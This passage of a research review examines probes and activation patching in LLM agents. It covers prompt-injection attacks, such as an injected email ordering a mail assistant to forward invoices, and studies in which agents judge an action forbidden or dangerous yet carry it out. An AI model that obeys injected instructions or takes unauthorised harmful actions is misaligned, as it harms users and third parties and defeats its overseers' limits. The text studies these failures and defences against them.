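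Interventions gave clearer results for the action probe. Pushing the activations along its direction corrected between 66.2% and 100% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and task. The researchers did not steer along the need direction, because no output directly shows what the model believes about its need for a tool. Instead, they used the need probe to decide when to force or block the token that opens a tool call. This reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the information that the probe detects.

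*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) provides some evidence that such a probe detects more than the agent's coming choice. On held-out steps that required a tool, the probe for GPT-OSS 20B detected the need 74% of the time. In a separate replay, it flagged about 75% of the steps at which the agent should have called a tool but didn't. A probe that mainly detected the choice would have flagged far fewer of these. The GPT-OSS 20B probe also raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that required no tool.

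### Information that is readable but unused

With suitable controls, a high AUROC shows that information is linearly readable at a particular layer and position, but not that the model uses it. The injected text is still in the context, and the network may carry traces of it that no later computation uses. Jayabahu raises the same possibility about the secret bit, which the prompt states explicitly.

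A low AUROC doesn't prove that the information is absent. The model may encode it at another position or in a form that no linear probe can read, and patching can sometimes reveal an influence that a probe misses. When frozen and refitted probes both fail, as in one condition of *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, the signal has not just moved to a new direction at that location, though it could still exist elsewhere.

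A probe's label may also misdescribe what the probe detects. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly each model endorsed 128 statements about its situation and compared the answers with the probe's scores. In all eight models, another statement matched the scores better than the statement that a prompt-injection risk was present. In Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. A legitimate message could also contain such a directive. A defence might therefore change whether the model represents the stranger's instruction as authorised without changing this probe's scores.

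## Activation patching and where tool choice can be changed

Activation patching tests whether information that a probe can read also affects the model's next action. Researchers copy an internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. These patches can change which tool an agent calls, and even whether it obeys an attacker. But most successful patches act late in the network, where the copied state already contains the choice, so they reveal little about how the model reached it.

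### One patch, step by step

Yu and colleagues patched a choice between two tools, a calculator and a weather service. An experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. In the donor run, the model processes one prompt ("Show me the weather in Reykjavik now") while the software stores its residual-stream vectors.
2. In the recipient run, the same model processes another prompt ("Could you compute 24 plus 76?"), which normally leads it to name the calculator.
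3. The experimenter picks a layer and a token position, in this case the decision position.
4. When the recipient run reaches that layer, the software replaces the vector at that position with the donor's vector. The text, the weights and the vectors at all other positions stay as they were, and the remaining layers run normally.
5. The experimenter compares the output with that of an unpatched recipient run, using a metric chosen in advance.

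The metric can determine whether a patch appears to have an effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the margin of the donor's tool over the recipient's averaged −7.95 before patching. A patch at layer 14 raised it by 2.3, which multiplies the odds of the donor's tool by about 10 but leaves the recipient's tool far ahead. A patch at layer 16 raised it by 14.3, to +6.36, which reversed the choice. An experimenter who counted only reversed choices would find no effect at layer 14. As Yu and colleagues note, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that patching results depend on the metric and the prompts compared.

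### Testing both directions, and the controls

Patching in one direction tests whether a state is sufficient to produce a choice, and patching in the other tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the mail assistant forwards the invoices in one run and ignores the stranger's email in another. If copying a state from the first run into the second makes the assistant forward the invoices, that state is sufficient. If replacing it in the first run with the corresponding state from the second stops the assistant from forwarding them, it is necessary. The two tests can disagree if the model stores the attacker's order at two positions, because either copy may be enough to cause the attack, and replacing only one won't stop it.

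Several controls help rule out bugs and chance effects. A self-patch replaces a state with an identical copy, so any change in the output points to a bug. A random vector of the same size as the real change shows how often an arbitrary disturbance alters the choice. A patch at the wrong position or layer shows whether the location matters. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Yu and colleagues shifted the margin by 25.5 with the correct patch at layer 18. A random direction shifted it by −0.87, and patches at other positions shifted it by less than 0.18.

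### Patching between a defended and an undefended agent

To study a defence, the experimenter gives two runs the same task and attack, switches the defence on in only one, and copies the model's internal state from each run into the other. The two patched runs and the two unpatched runs together cover all four combinations of defence setting and internal state that mediation analysis requires.

The words shared by the two prompts must also be at the same positions. Suppose the description of a safe tool adds 60 tokens near the start of the mail assistant's prompt. A word of the stranger's email then moves from position 700 to position 760, so copying position 700 into position 700 would mix up different words. The experimenter could match the words one by one, but the patch would still transfer the effects of prompt length and of an extra tool along with those of the safety label. The neutral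 tool already needed for the behavioural comparison solves both problems if its description also has 60 tokens and is in the same place, because the two prompts then differ only in what the added tool is for.

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. They first made the benign prompts by deleting the malicious instruction, and the probes reached perfect accuracy from the difference in length alone. Accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.99 when they replaced the instruction with a harmless one of equal length. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) also matched lengths in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*. In one aircraft-maintenance task, they replaced a garbled string designed to override the model's safety training with a description of a river valley about the same number of tokens long.

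These models process text from left to right, so a defence can affect only the vectors at its own tokens and later ones. Tool descriptions come before tool results, so a safe tool's description can alter how the model processes the stranger's email. A reminder placed after the email does not change the vectors at the email's tokens, so any change in how the model represents the email must appear at later positions, and the experimenter has to patch there.

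### Instruction or data?

Yu and colleagues asked whether a model distinguishes instructions from data, and at which layers this distinction can change its choice of tool. They began with probes, using prompts designed to separate a command's role from its format. Each command appeared after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", both with and without quotation marks. Sixty commands and six sets of phrasings gave 1,440 prompts per model.

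The strictest test reversed the relationship between role and quotation marks after training, so a probe that had learned to detect quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

For the patches, they defined a role direction d at each layer, using the average vectors μ for instructions and for data:

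d = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖

They then returned to the weather and calculator prompts and split the difference between the donor's vector h_D and the recipient's vector h into two parts. One patch copied only the part along the role direction, and the other copied everything else:

h_role = h + [d · (h_D − h)] d

h_rest = h_D − [d · (h_D − h)] d

The table shows how often each patch changed the tool chosen by Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers). The average shift in the margin is in brackets.

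| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% (0.14) | 0% (0.08) | 0% (0.06) |
| 12 | 0% (0.22) | 0% (0.11) | 0% (0.12) |
| 16 | 0% (1.21) | 0% (0.84) | 0% (0.41) |
| 18 | 100% (34.42) | 82% (28.51) | 4% (5.23) |
| 20 | 100% (41.05) | 96% (33.26) | 6% (6.81) |
| 22 | 100% (47.11) | 98% (38.64) | 7% (7.52) |

Yu and colleagues call this a readability–actionability gap, because a probe can read the role of a text at layers where changing the represented role has almost no effect on the choice of tool. However, replacing the whole state at layers 8 to 16 never changed the tool either, so the early failures are not specific to the role direction. At those layers, the decision position probably did not yet contain the choice of tool, and later layers could still compute it from the words of the request. In a six-tool version of the task, patches at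 layer 16 changed 25.6% of choices, so the layer at which patching starts to affect the choice depends on the task.

The late successes are hard to interpret because the donor and recipient prompts in these pairs have the same role. Both are direct requests from the user, and they differ only in the tool they need. If the role direction encoded only the difference between instructions and data, the two prompts should have had similar values along it, and the patch should have done very little. Instead, the patch produced 81% of the whole-state shift at layer 20.

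This is probably because the role direction also encodes what the model is about to do. The model prepares to calculate after "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and to summarise after "Summarize this note". The difference between the two averages at the decision position would therefore include both the role and the coming action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch tests sensitivity along this direction and does not isolate a contrast in role. The results for layers 18 to 22 may show where the model represents its choice of action, rather than where its representation of the text's role begins to affect that choice.

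Patching a single direction can also activate a dormant pathway, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for weather requests and −1 for calculator requests, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but raising it would make the model choose the weather tool. Copying the whole weather state (1, 0) into a calculator run at (−1, 0) does not change the tool. Patching only the component along the direction (1, 1) moves the calculator run to (0, 1), so the model chooses the weather tool, although neither number controls the choice in normal runs.

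In that example, the partial patch has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, and copying the remaining part pushes the choice the other way. Neither pattern appears in the table. Yu and colleagues also computed their direction from averages instead of searching for one that changes the answer, which makes this problem less likely.

### From tool names to attacks

The same researchers then patched agents under attack, using pairs of AgentDojo runs in a simulated Slack workspace. The runs in each pair had the same user task and similar tool output, but the agent obeyed the injected instruction in one and resisted it in the other. Copying the hijacked state into the resisting run at layer 20 raised the attack success rate to 65.4%. The reverse patch lowered the rate in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. In the resisting runs, control patches that used random directions, unrelated states or other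 positions gave success rates of only 5.6–7.5%. Both effects are large, but the copied states contained everything that differed between the runs, including any harmful call the model was about to make.

To avoid needing a donor, they also edited states along a fixed direction:

h ← h − λ · max(0, d · h − μ_clean) · d

The term μ_clean is the average value of d · h on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The experiment compared several directions on 240 new attacks in the Slack environment, using Qwen-2.5-7B.

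| Edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Random direction | 34.2% |
| Role direction from the controlled prompts | 33.8% |
| Average of hijacked runs minus average of resisting runs | 21.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with rates of 32.5% without an edit, 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the direction from attack outcomes. The role direction, which separates instructions from data, hardly affected these attacks. The direction that lowered the rate was derived from what the agents did, so it may largely encode the harmful action itself.

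These edits can also produce states that the model would never reach naturally, a problem that Grant and colleagues raised in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The Slack edits used λ = 32, so if d · h is 6 and the harmless average is 5, the edit subtracts 32 and leaves −26. Benign utility changed by less than two percentage points, so the edit did not simply break the model. An effect at such an extreme value shows that the model is sensitive to the direction, but it does not show that the model relies on that direction in normal runs.

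The effect of the edit depended strongly on its position. In another set of 96 attacks on Qwen, the attack success rate was 84.4% without an edit. Editing the decision position at layer 20 lowered it to 31.3%, editing the injected text lowered it to 28.1%, and editing a random token left it at 83.3%. An edit to the injected text cannot set the next token directly. It works only by changing what later positions take from that text, which is consistent with a change in how the model represents the attack. But the direction again came from attack outcomes, so it is unclear which property of the text the edit changed.

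A single edit was also less reliable when the agent had already taken several steps. Moving the edit at the decision position from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the attack success rate from 31.3% to 54.2% overall, and from 38.6% to 84.1% among runs at the third step or later. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall rate to 32.3%. The attacker's text stays in the context, so the model can probably recover the instruction from unedited positions.

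Edits that worked on one source of text rarely worked on another, even though the text's role could still be read from the activations. When Yu and colleagues removed the part of the activations that identified the source, such as a tool result or the agent's stored memory, the AUROC for role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. But a direction learned from synthetic tool outputs cut attack success in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% and barely affected attacks in Slack or through memory. A direction learned from memory reduced the success of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but did little against attacks in tool outputs. The edit gave no protection when attackers adapted their messages to Llama's fixed direction (attack success was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it).

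### When probes and patches disagree

Yu and colleagues found information that a probe could read before patching it had an effect. Syed and Yasaei instead used patching to find a signal that linear probes missed. They compared malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions, such as an order to change an email's recipient, with the same instructions in the user's message. Probes were accurate on whichever of these two channels they were trained on, but their accuracy often fell close to chance on the other. At layer 64 of Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 0.91–0.95 within a channel and 0.50–0.55 across channels.

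The patches copied the state at the last prompt token from malicious prompts into benign ones, and vice versa. At layers 48 and 64, patching in either direction moved the output towards that of the prompt the state came from. But in 44 of the 50 cases, the malicious and benign prompts led to the same first token without patching. In the other six, the malicious state changed the benign prompt's first token in five, and the benign state restored the benign token in all six.

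Linear probes found malicious content within each channel but did not find a single direction common to both. Syed and Yasaei conclude that the model encodes this content in a non-linear form. However, their patches copied the whole state, including any information specific to the channel or to the model's coming choice, so the patching results do not show that a shared signal exists in another form. Patching from a user-message prompt into a tool-description prompt would test this more directly. The poor transfer between channels is another reason to expect a frozen probe to fail when a defence moves or wraps untrusted text.

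In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied customer-service agents whose earlier tool calls often supply information for later ones. For example, one call finds a customer's ID, and the next uses it to fetch an order. A probe on Qwen3-32B predicted which calls depended on which with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a baseline that used only the order of the calls.

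They then took 80 pairs of runs that differed in one such dependency and copied the state after the earlier call from one run (the donor) into the other. Patching a state almost automatically shifts the output of a probe that reads it, so they also measured the probe's output at a later, unpatched position. After a patch at layer 57, the output moved towards the donor's pattern in 87.5% of pairs, but by only 0.008 on average. The agent's next call never changed. Llama-3.3-70B showed larger shifts of about 0.07 to 0.08 in late layers, but its next call didn't change either. A control patch in the first layer also produced a shift of about 0.08, although with much more uncertainty.

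The agent may still take dependencies into account even though its calls did not change, because the patch was weak and left the customer's ID in the context at other positions. But the experiment shows why we cannot infer a change in behaviour from a change in a probe's output.

### Late states contain the choice

In experiments that involved no attack, Gong and colleagues used their pairs of "write" and "discuss" prompts to find which layers and positions determine whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool. In early layers, a patch at the verb had the most effect. In later layers, the effect moved to the decision position, and by layer 24 a patch there produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt. This supports the explanation that Yu and colleagues' early-layer patches failed because the relevant information was still at other positions.

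Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference in layer 24 activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a tool-call vector. Adding it to the "discuss" runs raised the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" runs had the opposite effect. Once rescaled, the vector from coding tasks also worked perfectly in tests with web search, database queries and email. In long customer-service conversations, adding the original vector produced a tool call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions in either test.

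The vector evidently encodes a decision to call some tool, whatever the reason. Other tests suggest that the model calls a tool by default. With only the formatting template in the prompt, and no role instructions or tool descriptions, it almost always called one, even on "discuss" prompts. In the full prompt, verbs like "discuss" activated features that worked against this default, and switching off the five strongest raised the share of calls on those prompts from 0% to 25.5%. A defence that adds text could strengthen similar features and reduce all tool calls, harmful or not. This may be why a warning led Mistral-Nemo-12B to write plans instead of acting. Measuring the tool-call vector in the defended runs could test this.

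Wu and colleagues studied the next part of the choice, which tool to call. For each pair of tools, they computed a steering direction by subtracting the average state for one tool from the average state for the other. At the last layer, adding this direction worked like raising the score of the target tool's name. On every model they tested, supplying the first token of that name switched more pairs than steering did. When they removed the parts of the direction that directly raise the scores of tool names, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer, but 92–100% of the switches remained in the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage.

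The measured success rate again depended heavily on the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues' ICML abstract reports that steering switched 77–100% of calls, and attributes the effect almost entirely to the direction that produces the first token of the tool's name. The full paper counts a switch only when the model writes the target tool's complete name, and reports 56–78% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. With 150 tools on the list, success was close to 100% when the researchers checked only the first token and 20–25% when they checked the whole name.

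Given these findings, a successful late patch does not favour the representation-level explanation. Even if adding a safe tool doesn't change how the mail assistant represents the stranger's email, the late states with and without the tool differ, because one encodes a call to the safe tool and the other a call to `forward_email`. Swapping these states would therefore swap the calls under either explanation.

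### Patching in the effect of a safety message

Wang and colleagues came closest to patching between a defended and an undefended agent. They stopped eight open-weight agents partway through simulated office tasks, just before an action, and added one of two messages. The safety message told the agent to check whether its next actions could cause harm or exceed its permissions, and to continue with any legitimate work. The neutral message told it to review the available information and the remaining work. Half the tasks included a request for an unauthorised action.

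The safety message's effect varied widely between models. In 85.7% of these tasks, Qwen3-14B carried out the unauthorised action whichever message it received, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. The safety message led Gemma-3-12B to properly complete 19.3% of tasks that it had not completed properly with the neutral message. Mistral-Small-24B failed 13.1% of the harmless tasks with the safety message but not with the neutral one.

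The researchers then copied the last-token state from the safety run into the neutral run. They counted a success only if the patched agent's first tool call matched the safety run's call exactly, including all arguments. The table shows their total results for the eight models, using only pairs in which the two messages had led to different calls before patching.

| Outcome with the safety message | Pairs | Late patch | Patch at half depth | Random change in late layer |
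|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task safely, unlike with the neutral message | 100 | 65% | 36% | 28% |
| Agent acted unsafely, as with the neutral message | 117 | 58% | 41% | 35% |
| Agent failed a harmless task it could otherwise complete | 80 | 65% | 36% | 30% |

Self-patches never changed the call. Random changes reproduced the safety run's exact call in about a third of cases, which makes the 65% much less impressive. The model was probably about equally likely to make either call, so almost any disturbance could switch it from one to the other. The samples for individual models contained only 5 to 23 pairs, and the late patch beat the random change at the 5% significance level in 5 of 23 comparisons.

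The late patch was at the last or second-to-last layer in every model, where Wang and colleagues had found the largest effect on the next-token logits. They call this a late-commit pattern. Some of it is unavoidable, because a patch close to the output leaves little computation that could undo it. When Syed and Yasaei patched the last layer of GPT-OSS 120B, they reproduced 100% of the donor's effect, because the patched state at that layer completely determines the output.

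Wang and colleagues argue that the exact matches in the arguments show a real decision rather than just closeness to the output. But they patched only once, before the first new token, and an edit at the last layer sets only that token, as seen with the tools whose names began with "get". A different first token may have been enough to lead the agent to another complete call, with arguments taken from records that were in both prompts.

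The patch at half depth is more relevant to what the model represents, because it acts before most of the choice has formed. With this patch, the model's call matched the safety run's call only slightly more often than with the random change, and the random change was made at a different layer, so the comparison is not exact. The safety message also came after the unauthorised request, so the vectors at the request's tokens were identical in both runs. If the message made the model represent the request as unauthorised, that change must have occurred at the message's tokens or later ones. Testing this would require patching the middle layers at those tokens, along a direction for "unauthorised" fixed before looking at the safety runs.

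## Whether an internal safety judgement controls the action

An action-level explanation assumes that a model can represent its situation correctly and still choose the wrong action. If the mail assistant always acted on how it represented the stranger's email, a defence could do little except change that representation. Several recent studies report models that judge an action unsafe and take it anyway, or whose activations contain the right answer when their output is wrong. Most of these studies examine how models choose in general, and only a few test a defence. They agree that a model's action can contradict its judgement, but leave open whether the judgement has little influence on the action or the experimenters edited the wrong part of the network.

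### One tool call, judged and chosen

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen and colleagues compared a model's verdict on a tool call with its preference for making that call. They gave Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B a user's task, a list of facts and several tools in a simulated workspace. The facts, such as whether the recipient was authorised to see the data, determined whether a policy permitted a particular call. One prompt proposed the call and asked for a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK. Another presented the same scenario and asked for the next action. The main tests used forbidden calls that would have worked, so the model had no practical reason to avoid them.

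The models often answered BLOCK correctly but still preferred the forbidden call. This happened in 16 of the 60 held-out test scenarios for Qwen, 35 for Mistral and all 60 for Gemma.

One possible reason is that the model loses track of the policy when it has to act. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the judgement prompts and applied it unchanged to the action prompts. They removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK from both sets of prompts and tested the probe on kinds of policy absent from its training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.875 on Qwen, 0.840 on Gemma and 0.756 on Mistral. These scores come from each model's best layer, so they are somewhat optimistic, but the information was clearly still readable.

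### Pushing the judgement towards BLOCK

The next experiment tested whether changing the judgement changes the action. It used two margins:

m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

m_A = ℓ(a_t) − log Σ exp ℓ(a)

The judgement margin m_J is negative when the model favours BLOCK. In the action margin m_A, a_t is the forbidden call, the sum runs over the alternative calls, and ℓ is a call's average log-probability per token. For example, if `forward_email` scores −0.2 and two alternatives score −1.2 and −2.2, m_A is 0.69, so the forbidden call outweighs the two alternatives combined.

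For each margin, Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which a small change to the model's state has the largest effect on the margin, and averaged it over the training scenarios. The judgement direction pushes the verdict towards BLOCK, and the action direction pushes the choice away from the forbidden call. They scaled both directions to the same length and added each to the state at the decision position of the action prompts.

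| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in m_A from the judgement direction | 0.0020 | −0.0017 | 0.0007 |
| Fall in m_A from the action direction | 0.0951 | 0.0457 | 0.0641 |
| First effect as a share of the second, ignoring sign | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Fall in m_A when the prompt contains the verdict BLOCK instead of ALLOW | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.152 |

The judgement direction reliably shifted the verdict on the judgement prompts but had almost no effect on the action. In Gemma, the small effect was towards the forbidden call. At other strengths, its effect on the action stayed below 11% of the action direction's effect in every model.

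A separate test put the safety judgement and the choice of action into one text. The model wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" and then, after "Final action:", scored the possible calls. The researchers edited the state just before the word BLOCK and kept the word itself fixed. The edit raised the log-odds of BLOCK by 4.2 in Qwen, 6.0 in Mistral and 18.7 in Gemma. The later action margin moved by no more than 0.0013, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a random edit. Adding the action direction at the later position moved that margin by 0.04 to 0.21.

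### What the judgement direction represents

The percentages in the table exaggerate the contrast, because the action direction has the advantage of coming from the gradient of the same margin that the experiment measures. The near-zero effect of the judgement direction is more informative, but its interpretation depends on what that direction encodes.

The judgement direction, taken from the gradient of m_J, may mainly encode that the model is about to write the word BLOCK. That gradient captures whatever changes the odds between BLOCK and ALLOW, and neither word is an available answer in the action prompt. If so, the experiment compared two late choices, one of a word and one of a tool call, and did not test the earlier representation of the call as forbidden. Gemma's results fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues added Gemma's action direction to the judgement prompts, the verdict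 moved towards ALLOW in all 60 cases, although the same direction made the forbidden call less likely. A direction that encoded "this is forbidden" should have moved the verdict towards BLOCK.

In another test, which used no gradients, they swapped the whole state just before the verdict between paired scenarios that differed only in whether the policy allowed the call. With the written verdict fixed, the later action barely changed. But the swap also barely changed the verdict, shifting m_J by at most 0.41 on average, compared with 4.2 to 18.7 for the gradient edits. Most of the information about the policy was probably still reaching the verdict from other token positions, so the swap may have left the model's representation of the policy largely intact.

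The clearest effects came from written text. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the verdict word. When the model then read its new verdict before acting, the action margin moved by 0.135 in the matching direction, compared with less than 0.001 when the swap left the word unchanged. Supplying the verdict word in the prompt had a similarly large effect in all three models.

Chen and colleagues also scored a fixed set of calls instead of letting the models write their own, so their results show shifts in preference, not how many actions were prevented. In the invented example, even Qwen's larger edit would only reduce the margin from 0.69 to about 0.59, and the model would still prefer `forward_email`. They edited one position at a time, while the policy remained readable in the rest of the prompt.

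### Decisions that form in the written reasoning

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a similar contrast between text and activations in a task unrelated to safety. GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it choose a move immediately and recorded the probability of each move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

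They then examined the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens before an interruption. A non-linear probe could predict from these how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Edits at the same tokens had much less effect:

| Intervention | Choice switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
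| Adding a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing the states of all 12 tokens with those from another run | 20.8% |
| Adding a sentence in favour of that move, when the model was undecided | 100% |
| Adding the same sentence, when the model was almost certain | 62.5% |

Here the model counts as "undecided" if the move it eventually made had a probability below 0.7, and as "almost certain" if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

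The model may still have used the information in those activations. The researchers write, "These results do not show that the represented information is causally unused". They knew of no steering direction that reliably worked in this model, so they had no positive control to show that an edit of this kind could succeed.

The probe detected how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move the model chose. The earlier reasoning also stayed in the context unedited, where the model could read it again, so editing 12 tokens may have left most of the basis for its choice unchanged.

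### Agents that recognise a harm and continue

Behavioural studies can test realistic agents, but they have to ask the model for its judgement or look for it in the written reasoning. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 328 risky situations. The models recognised the risk in more than 98% of short abstract descriptions and, on average, in 78.2% of full records of an agent's actions. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases.

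The test design probably widens this gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed both recognition tests. The researchers also selected the situations from runs in which an agent had done something risky.

Their defences provide better evidence that the models had usable knowledge. Safety guidelines in the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of safe runs from 9.1% to 53.6%. With a verifier, the share was 72.3%. The verifier was the same model in a separate role, which received an abstract description of each proposed action and returned a written criticism if it found a risk. The weights did not change, so the model could already recognise many of these risks, but while acting it either had not recognised them or had not used that recognition.

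*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares recognition of danger with action more carefully. It tests computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, on 600 tasks in which no single screen reveals a danger. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, which in this case might set the water at 32 °C, and the website always offers a safe alternative.

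The researchers showed models the pages from a task and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning on, the models answered STOP for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless twins. As agents, the same models carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered STOP to 81–89% of the ones they carried out. The low rate on the harmless twins shows that the models were not answering STOP to everything. Tang and colleagues' recognition tests lack this check.

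Zhou and colleagues also tested a simple defence on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, and compared this with stating the actual danger in either the colleague's email or the user's instruction. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
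|---|---|---|
| No warning | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| Instruction to check the screen | 55.5% | 28.3% |
| Danger stated in the email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| Danger stated in the user's instruction | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The checking instruction reduced harmful actions by 22.1 percentage points without reasoning and 21.7 points with it, compared with matching undefended runs. It lowered the completion of harmless tasks by only 5.4 and 2.7 points, so the agent was not just refusing to work. The instruction may have led the agent to detect more dangers or to give more weight to those it had already detected.

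A further experiment suggests that a large part of the problem was that the agent didn't notice the danger. Zhou and colleagues paused the agent on the final page, just before it confirmed the booking, and asked whether the action should go ahead. The agent answered STOP in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the warning about the person was on the website's own record, but in only 2–14% when it had read the warning earlier in an email. The model could recognise the danger when it saw all the pages together, but it often failed to do so at this final step.

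In 81–87% of the harmful runs by a later build of DeepSeek, the agent wrote down the danger before confirming the action. This seems to show a conflict between judgement and action, but the software did not pass reasoning from earlier turns back to the model. The agent could have described the danger on one page and no longer had that description in its context when it confirmed the booking on another. Runs in which the agent states the danger and confirms the action in the same turn would be the most convincing evidence of a conflict.

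The gap between recognising a harmful task and refusing it was much smaller in the proprietary models. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful tasks and completed 78.4% of the matched harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its lowest reasoning effort, carried out 3.6% of the harmful tasks and completed 83.6% of the harmless ones. Three other proprietary configurations were also safe but completed far fewer of the harmless tasks.

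An agent's choice of action also depends on whether it has a safe way to finish its task. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compares pairs of scenarios that share a goal but differ in whether a safe route to it exists. Frontier models acted unsafely in 27–40% of scenarios without a safe route and 5–7% of those with one. An action-level explanation predicts such a difference, but changing the scenario could also change how risky the request looks to the model.

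### A hazard probe for patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly extreme gap between internal knowledge and output. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent attention. A probe on the model's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written advice flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%).

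The two percentages measure different things, because AUROC describes how well the probe ranks pairs of messages, not how many hazards it would catch at a particular threshold. The software also scored the advice by matching keywords, so it missed many valid warnings, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9%.

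The probe may also have relied partly on who wrote each message. Doctors wrote half of the messages for the study, and the other half came from real patients. The doctors' messages included 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that used only the message's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The activations probably contain information about hazards, but less than one would infer from the 98.2% figure.

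Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes by editing its activations. Their most successful edit added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards at one layer. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method fixed the values of 20 features associated with hazards and changed no verdicts. Fixing random features had no effect either, so this method may have been too weak to test whether the model uses the hazard information.

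### Were the edits too narrow or in the wrong place?

These edits may instead have failed because the model uses its safety judgement when it acts, but encodes it along a different direction or at different positions from those the experimenters changed. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Represented but Not Used*. They trained probes to identify which of an agent's available actions would lead to the best result in a maze and on a simulated shopping site. In 34–58% of the maze positions, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one.

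Editing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers then compared the model's states when a maze cell was blocked and when it was free, learned how the states changed with the value of each move, and added that change to the activations instead. This edit shifted the agent's choices much more consistently, mainly in late layers, while random edits of the same size did not. Applying it throughout a run raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the maze from 14% to 30%.

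A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information. The successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses it, either. Blocking a cell often changes the model's next move, so the learned change may include the choice of move itself, as many successful late patches do.

Sometimes no single direction may be suitable for steering. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, could partly predict when a model would reason its way to a wrong answer on medical questions, but none of the 29 ways of steering it improved its accuracy. Liu could steer refusals with the same software, so the failures were not due to a bug. About 88% of the direction that marked these errors overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with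 the computation the model needs to answer the question.

A probe may find accurate information while the model acts on a poorer representation of the same fact. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that this mismatch is one way the model fails to use what it has, rather than a rival explanation. That is a reasonable account of the gap, but the distinction still matters for defences. A defence could improve the representation the model acts on without affecting the one the probe reads. The probe would then show no change, and the researcher would wrongly favour an action-level explanation.

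A better experiment would start by measuring how much the policy affects the action. Chen and colleagues' paired scenarios suit this because each pair differs only in whether the policy allows the call. If rewriting the policy hardly changes the action margin, the model makes little use of the policy when it acts. If the margin changes a lot, some internal state must carry the policy's influence, and the experimenter can look for it.

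In the search, the experimenter would copy states from the "allowed" run into the "forbidden" run, first at the tokens that state the policy and then at later positions, in early and middle layers, and measure both the verdict and the action after each copy. If some copies changed the verdict as much as rewriting the policy does but did not change the action, while copies elsewhere changed the action, the verdict and the action would depend on separate internal states. If the same copies changed both, the earlier edits were probably in the wrong place. The experimenter would also ask about the policy in different words to check whether a copy had changed more than the model's use of the word BLOCK.

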